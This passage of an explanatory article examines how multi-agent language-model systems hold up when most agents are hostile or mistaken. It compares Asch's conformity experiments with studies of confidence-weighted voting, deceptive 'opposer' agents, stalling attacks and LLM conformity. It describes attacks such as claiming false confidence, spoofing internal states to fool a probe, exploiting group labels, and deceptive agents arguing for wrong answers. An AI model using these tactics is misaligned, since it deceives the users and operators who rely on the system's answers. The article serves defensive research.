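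A single opponent raised errors to only 3.6%, two raised them to 13.6% and three to 31.8%. Larger majorities added little, and the error rate with 15 opponents was 31.2%. People find it much harder to be the only honest member of a group than to be one of two. One truthful partner cut errors to about a quarter of their usual level. Errors also fell, to 9%, when one confederate broke with the majority by choosing a line that was even further off than theirs. When a truthful partner joined the majority after six rounds, errors rose again to about the level for students who had never had a partner.

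Some students told Asch that they had yielded to avoid spoiling his results, and others that they had decided they must be wrong. The second reason would normally be a good one, because seven independent observers who each err less than 1% of the time would almost never make the same mistake together. But these students wrongly assumed that the others were independent and sincere.

### Six weaker models and one stronger one

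The closest test with language models is by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They connected seven models in a network and labelled six of them Byzantine. The models answered school mathematics problems and, in a separate test, questions that check whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

The network chooses an answer by a vote weighted by confidence:

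- Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score C between 0 and 1.
- An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's confidence is higher than its own.
- The network picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. If two answers tie, the one with more supporters wins.

In symbols, the chosen answer is

R = arg max over r of ( (1/|Aᵣ|) · Σ Cᵢ , |Aᵣ| ),

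where Aᵣ is the set of agents that support answer r, the sum runs over those agents, and the second entry only breaks ties. Suppose the honest agent answers 35 with confidence 0.9, and the six others answer 40 with confidence 0.6. A majority vote picks 40 by six to one. The weighted vote picks 35, because 0.9 is more than 0.6.

Zheng and colleagues obtained the confidence scores in two ways. One was to ask each model to state a number. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states. While a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, typically 4,096, for every word or piece of a word. The probe averages these lists over the whole answer at one middle layer, compresses the result to 256 numbers, h, and computes

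C = σ(w · h + b),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights w and b come from training on answers already marked right or wrong, so C estimates the chance that the answer is correct.

The table shows the percentage of the seven agents that had the right answer before and after the exchange. The probe gave the same results for both tasks.

| Network | Stated confidence, mathematics | Stated confidence, safety | Probe, either task |
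|---|---|---|---|
| All agents connected | 70.00 → 90.00 | 25.71 → 30.00 | 14.29 → 100 |
| Star with the honest agent at the centre | 61.43 → 100 | 21.43 → 42.86 | 14.29 → 100 |
| Chain | 70.00 → 81.43 | 31.43 → 31.43 | 14.29 → 42.86 |
| Star with a faulty agent at the centre | 67.14 → 68.57 | 17.14 → 4.29 | 14.29 → 28.57 |

The 28.57% in the last row is two agents out of seven, which is what a single exchange of answers would produce. The honest agent is at the edge of the star, so only the centre receives its answer. The centre switches to the right answer, but the other five agents receive only the centre's original wrong one. In a chain, the honest agent has up to two neighbours, which gives up to three out of seven. These low percentages measure only how far the right answer spread. With the probe, the final vote was still right for every question in every network, because it compares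 the confidence of all seven agents.

### Sincere mistakes and feigned confidence

The six "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that received the same ordinary prompts as the honest agent, and none of them tried to mislead anyone. In the tests with stated confidence, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the others were GPT-3.5-turbo. In the tests with the probe, they were Llama 3.1 and its predecessor Llama 3, respectively. When all the agents were connected, 70% of them had the correct mathematics answer before they exchanged anything, so the other six were right at least 65% of the time, even if the honest agent was always right. Zheng and colleagues say that language models often exceed the classical limit of one third faulty agents, but that limit is for faulty agents that may lie in any way, and these agents weren't trying to lie.

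The questions also favoured the honest agent. Each task had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues picked because stronger models tend to get them right and weaker ones wrong. In the probe tests, exactly one agent in seven began with the right answer. The experiment therefore tested whether an honest agent that needed no help could win over sincere but mistaken teammates, not whether it could resist hostile ones. Ten correct votes out of ten is weak evidence of a high success rate, since a method that works 74% of the time would get all ten right about one time in 20. On a larger set of mathematics answers, the probe misjudged about 15%, so a larger and less selective test would probably have produced some wrong votes.

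An attacker can defeat the stated-confidence version by claiming a confidence of 1. In the example above, the honest agent with confidence 0.9 would then drop its correct answer and adopt the attacker's. One attacker can overrule even six honest agents this way, because the number of supporters matters only in a tie. If the honest agent also states a confidence of 1, the averages tie, and six attackers with the same answer win because they outnumber it.

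The probe is harder to fool but requires access to the internal states of every agent, including the hostile ones. An attacker that runs its model on its own computer can refuse to share those states, or send a copy of the states from a correct answer. Whoever runs the probe therefore has to control all seven models, and has the same role as the trusted referee in refereed delegation. The probe was also trained only on sincere answers. A model that works out the right answer and then deliberately writes a wrong one might have quite different internal states from one that is mistaken, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test that case.

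### Letting the receiver judge

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, carried out the attack on stated confidence. Their adversary sends a weak model's answer to some other question and claims a confidence of 1. They compared Zheng and colleagues' vote with a method of their own, in which agents ignore what others say about their confidence. In each round an agent

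- solves the problem and scores each neighbour's answer itself;
- discards up to F neighbours whose answers score lower than its own, starting with the lowest;
- reconsiders its answer in the light of those that remain, with the option of keeping it.

The table shows the accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after six rounds in a fully connected network of seven. In the first three rows, the team also includes two weaker honest models.

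| Questions | Strong model | Adversaries | Vote by stated confidence | Receiver scores the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 7 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense | GPT-5 | 1 of 7 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 of 7 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025, a mathematics contest | GPT-5.6-sol | 3 of 7 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

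These results confirm that stated confidence is useless against a liar, even when the honest agents are strong models in the majority. They show less clearly how well the alternative works. The hostile agents gave answers to a different question, which a model should easily reject once it has solved the problem itself, and Lee and colleagues tested no subtler attack. On the HMMT problems, the honest agents answered everything correctly on their own but scored 7 points lower even with the better method. That method also takes 91 model calls per question, compared with seven if the seven agents answered alone.

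The theory behind the method doesn't cover the all-but-one case. Its guarantees require a network robustness level of at least F + 1, and no network of seven agents has a level above 4, so F can be at most 3. An agent could still apply the same filter with F = 6. It would then discard every teammate's answer that scored lower than its own and, if none remained, keep its original answer. This is the right policy against teammates that can only talk, if the agent's scores are reliable. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may score correct answers too low and keep its own wrong answer.

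*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) uses a separate group of evaluator models to score answers and limits the influence of extreme scores when combining them. The method requires honest majorities among both the evaluators and the models that write the answers, so it does not apply when only one agent is honest.

### Stalling instead of deceiving

Hostile agents can also do harm without persuading anyone. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each honest agent a whole number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on any one of these numbers. The game ended when two thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without agreement.

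Even with no hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Warning the larger model that hostile agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones, making a ninth to a third of the group hostile. Success fell further, and nearly all the failures were runs that reached the time limit. The hostile agents rarely led the group to a wrong number. If more than a third of the group is hostile, those agents can block the two-thirds vote needed to stop by never voting for it. A lone honest agent could therefore never end this game, however well it reasoned.

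### A reader without the passage

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested deception among language models, including a case in which every agent but one was deceptive. Seven models work in three layers. Three write arguments, three more read these and write their own, and an aggregator reads the second set and gives the final answer. They answer four-option multiple-choice questions about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. The aggregator never sees the passage, so it has to rely on the others. A deceptive agent receives a wrong answer and argues for it. A stronger kind, called an opposer, also argues against the right answer.

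One opposer can undo the benefit of the whole team. In the worst case Wolf and colleagues found, each agent had only part of the passage. The aggregator scored 37.9% alone, 92.8% with six truthful teammates and 44.3% after one of them became an opposer. On a different benchmark, made up of open-ended questions, one deceptive agent lowered the team's win rate against a reference model from 49.2% to 37.9%, just below the 38.1% its aggregator achieved alone.

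In the next table, the aggregator is a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and its truthful teammates have the full passage and the right answer.

| Opposers among the six teammates | Aggregator's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% |
| 1 | 87.8% |
| 4 | 29.4% |
| 6 (the all-but-one case) | 8.2% |
| No messages at all | 46.2% |

The aggregator could have scored 46.2% by ignoring its teammates, and 25% by picking options at random. With six opposers it scored 8.2%, and chose the answer they promoted 88.8% of the time. A larger model with 405 billion parameters scored 8.4%. Asch's students did much better, but they could see the lines, and nobody had told them to rely on the others. The aggregator was told to base its answer on the arguments it received, so part of the drop may come from following this instruction. A version that could disregard the arguments might do better, but Wolf and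 colleagues didn't test one with six opposers.

Access to the evidence wasn't always enough either. When the three opposers were in the first layer, the three truthful agents in the second layer had the passage and the right answer, yet the aggregator's accuracy was only 23.2%. It was 64.2% when the opposers were in the second layer. Apparently the truthful agents passed on much of what the opposers had told them, while opposers that read truthful arguments became less persuasive.

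Wolf and colleagues' best defence against a single opposer sorts the arguments into two groups by similarity and discards the smaller group. It raised accuracy from 44% to 82% in the worst case described above. But if most of the arguments are hostile, the same rule is likely to discard an honest one.

### Giving up right answers

Several recent studies repeat Asch's experiment with a language model as the student. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The tasks ranged from comparing lines to logic puzzles. On average, the models gave up their own judgement for the group's wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the rate fell to 6.7%.

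The rate was also higher when the other participants were labeled as members of the model's own group (16.7%) than when they were labeled as members of another (7.6%). An arbitrary division into "Group Blue" and "Group Green" was enough to produce this effect. Hostile teammates could exploit it by claiming to belong to the model's group, since nothing in the prompt proves membership.

An ally helped the models much less than it helped Asch's students. Adding one participant who gave the right answer made no clear difference if that participant belonged to the same group as the majority. If the majority shared the model's group and the ally didn't, the rate of yielding rose to 21.4%. Breaking the majority's unanimity therefore doesn't reliably protect a model, and a second honest agent may help it less than Asch's results would suggest.

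How often a model gives in to a wrong group depends heavily on the type of question. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that, across 23 open-weight models, a unanimous wrong group made a model drop its own correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, and on 71.0% of questions where it had to recall a fact without a list of options. One likely reason is that a list still shows the model the right answer, while without one the model has only its memory to weigh against several peers who agree.

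Newer models yield too, but not to just anything. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families on ten sentences with a missing word. They put each multiple-choice question to a model 100 times alone and 100 times after telling it that a number of other participants had all chosen a particular word. With ten such participants, the models chose that word more often by the following amounts, on average:

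| The word the others chose | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One the model itself often gave when asked the open question | 49 |
| A new word, close in meaning to the model's favourite | 30 |
| A new word, partly similar in meaning | 24 |
| A new word, far from it in meaning | 0 |

In the first row, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Several words can fit a sentence, and it may be sensible to follow the majority's preference, so much of this increase isn't error. The last row is more reassuring, since no model moved more than 2 points towards a word that was far off. By contrast, some of Asch's students still yielded when the majority's line was wrong by seven inches. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that a group might lead a model away from its answer through a series of small, plausible steps. They didn't test this, and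 hostile teammates in a long task would have plenty of time to try it.

### Tasks a lone model can check

A model that ignored its teammates would not be misled by hostile ones, but it would also lose the help of loyal ones. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* measures how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong and how often it accepts a right answer after making a mistake. As its title suggests, the remedies for conformity it examines improve one measure at the expense of the other.

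Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on its own, loyal teammates are always right, and hostile ones always agree on a wrong answer. If the teammates are hostile with probability h, a model that always follows them is right with probability 1 − h, so following them is better than working alone only if h is below 0.3. A model that can check any answer without error accepts the answers of loyal teammates and uses its own answer when the teammates are hostile, so it is right with probability 1 − 0.3h. That is 0.91 when h is 0.3, and still 0.7 when the teammates are certain to be hostile.

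A lone model is therefore most likely to hold out when it can check an answer itself, for example by reworking a calculation, substituting a solution back into an equation or running a program on test cases. The experiments fit this pattern. GPT-5.6-sol kept 93% accuracy on contest problems when it scored the answers itself, and step-by-step reasoning halved the rate at which models gave in to a wrong majority. Models did worst when they had to rely on memory alone for a fact or answer questions about a passage they couldn't see. The comparison is imperfect because these studies used different models and attacks, and the only one with six deliberate deceivers among seven agents used a task that the lone agent couldn't check. A model may also fail to use an available check, as did the truthful agents that had the passage but still relayed the opposers' claims.

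The number of hostile agents matters again when checks are imperfect. Suppose a model switches to any answer that passes its check, and each false answer has an independent 5% chance of passing. One hostile teammate succeeds 5% of the time, but if six each propose a different false answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The model can reduce this risk by keeping its own answer unless it finds a specific error in it.
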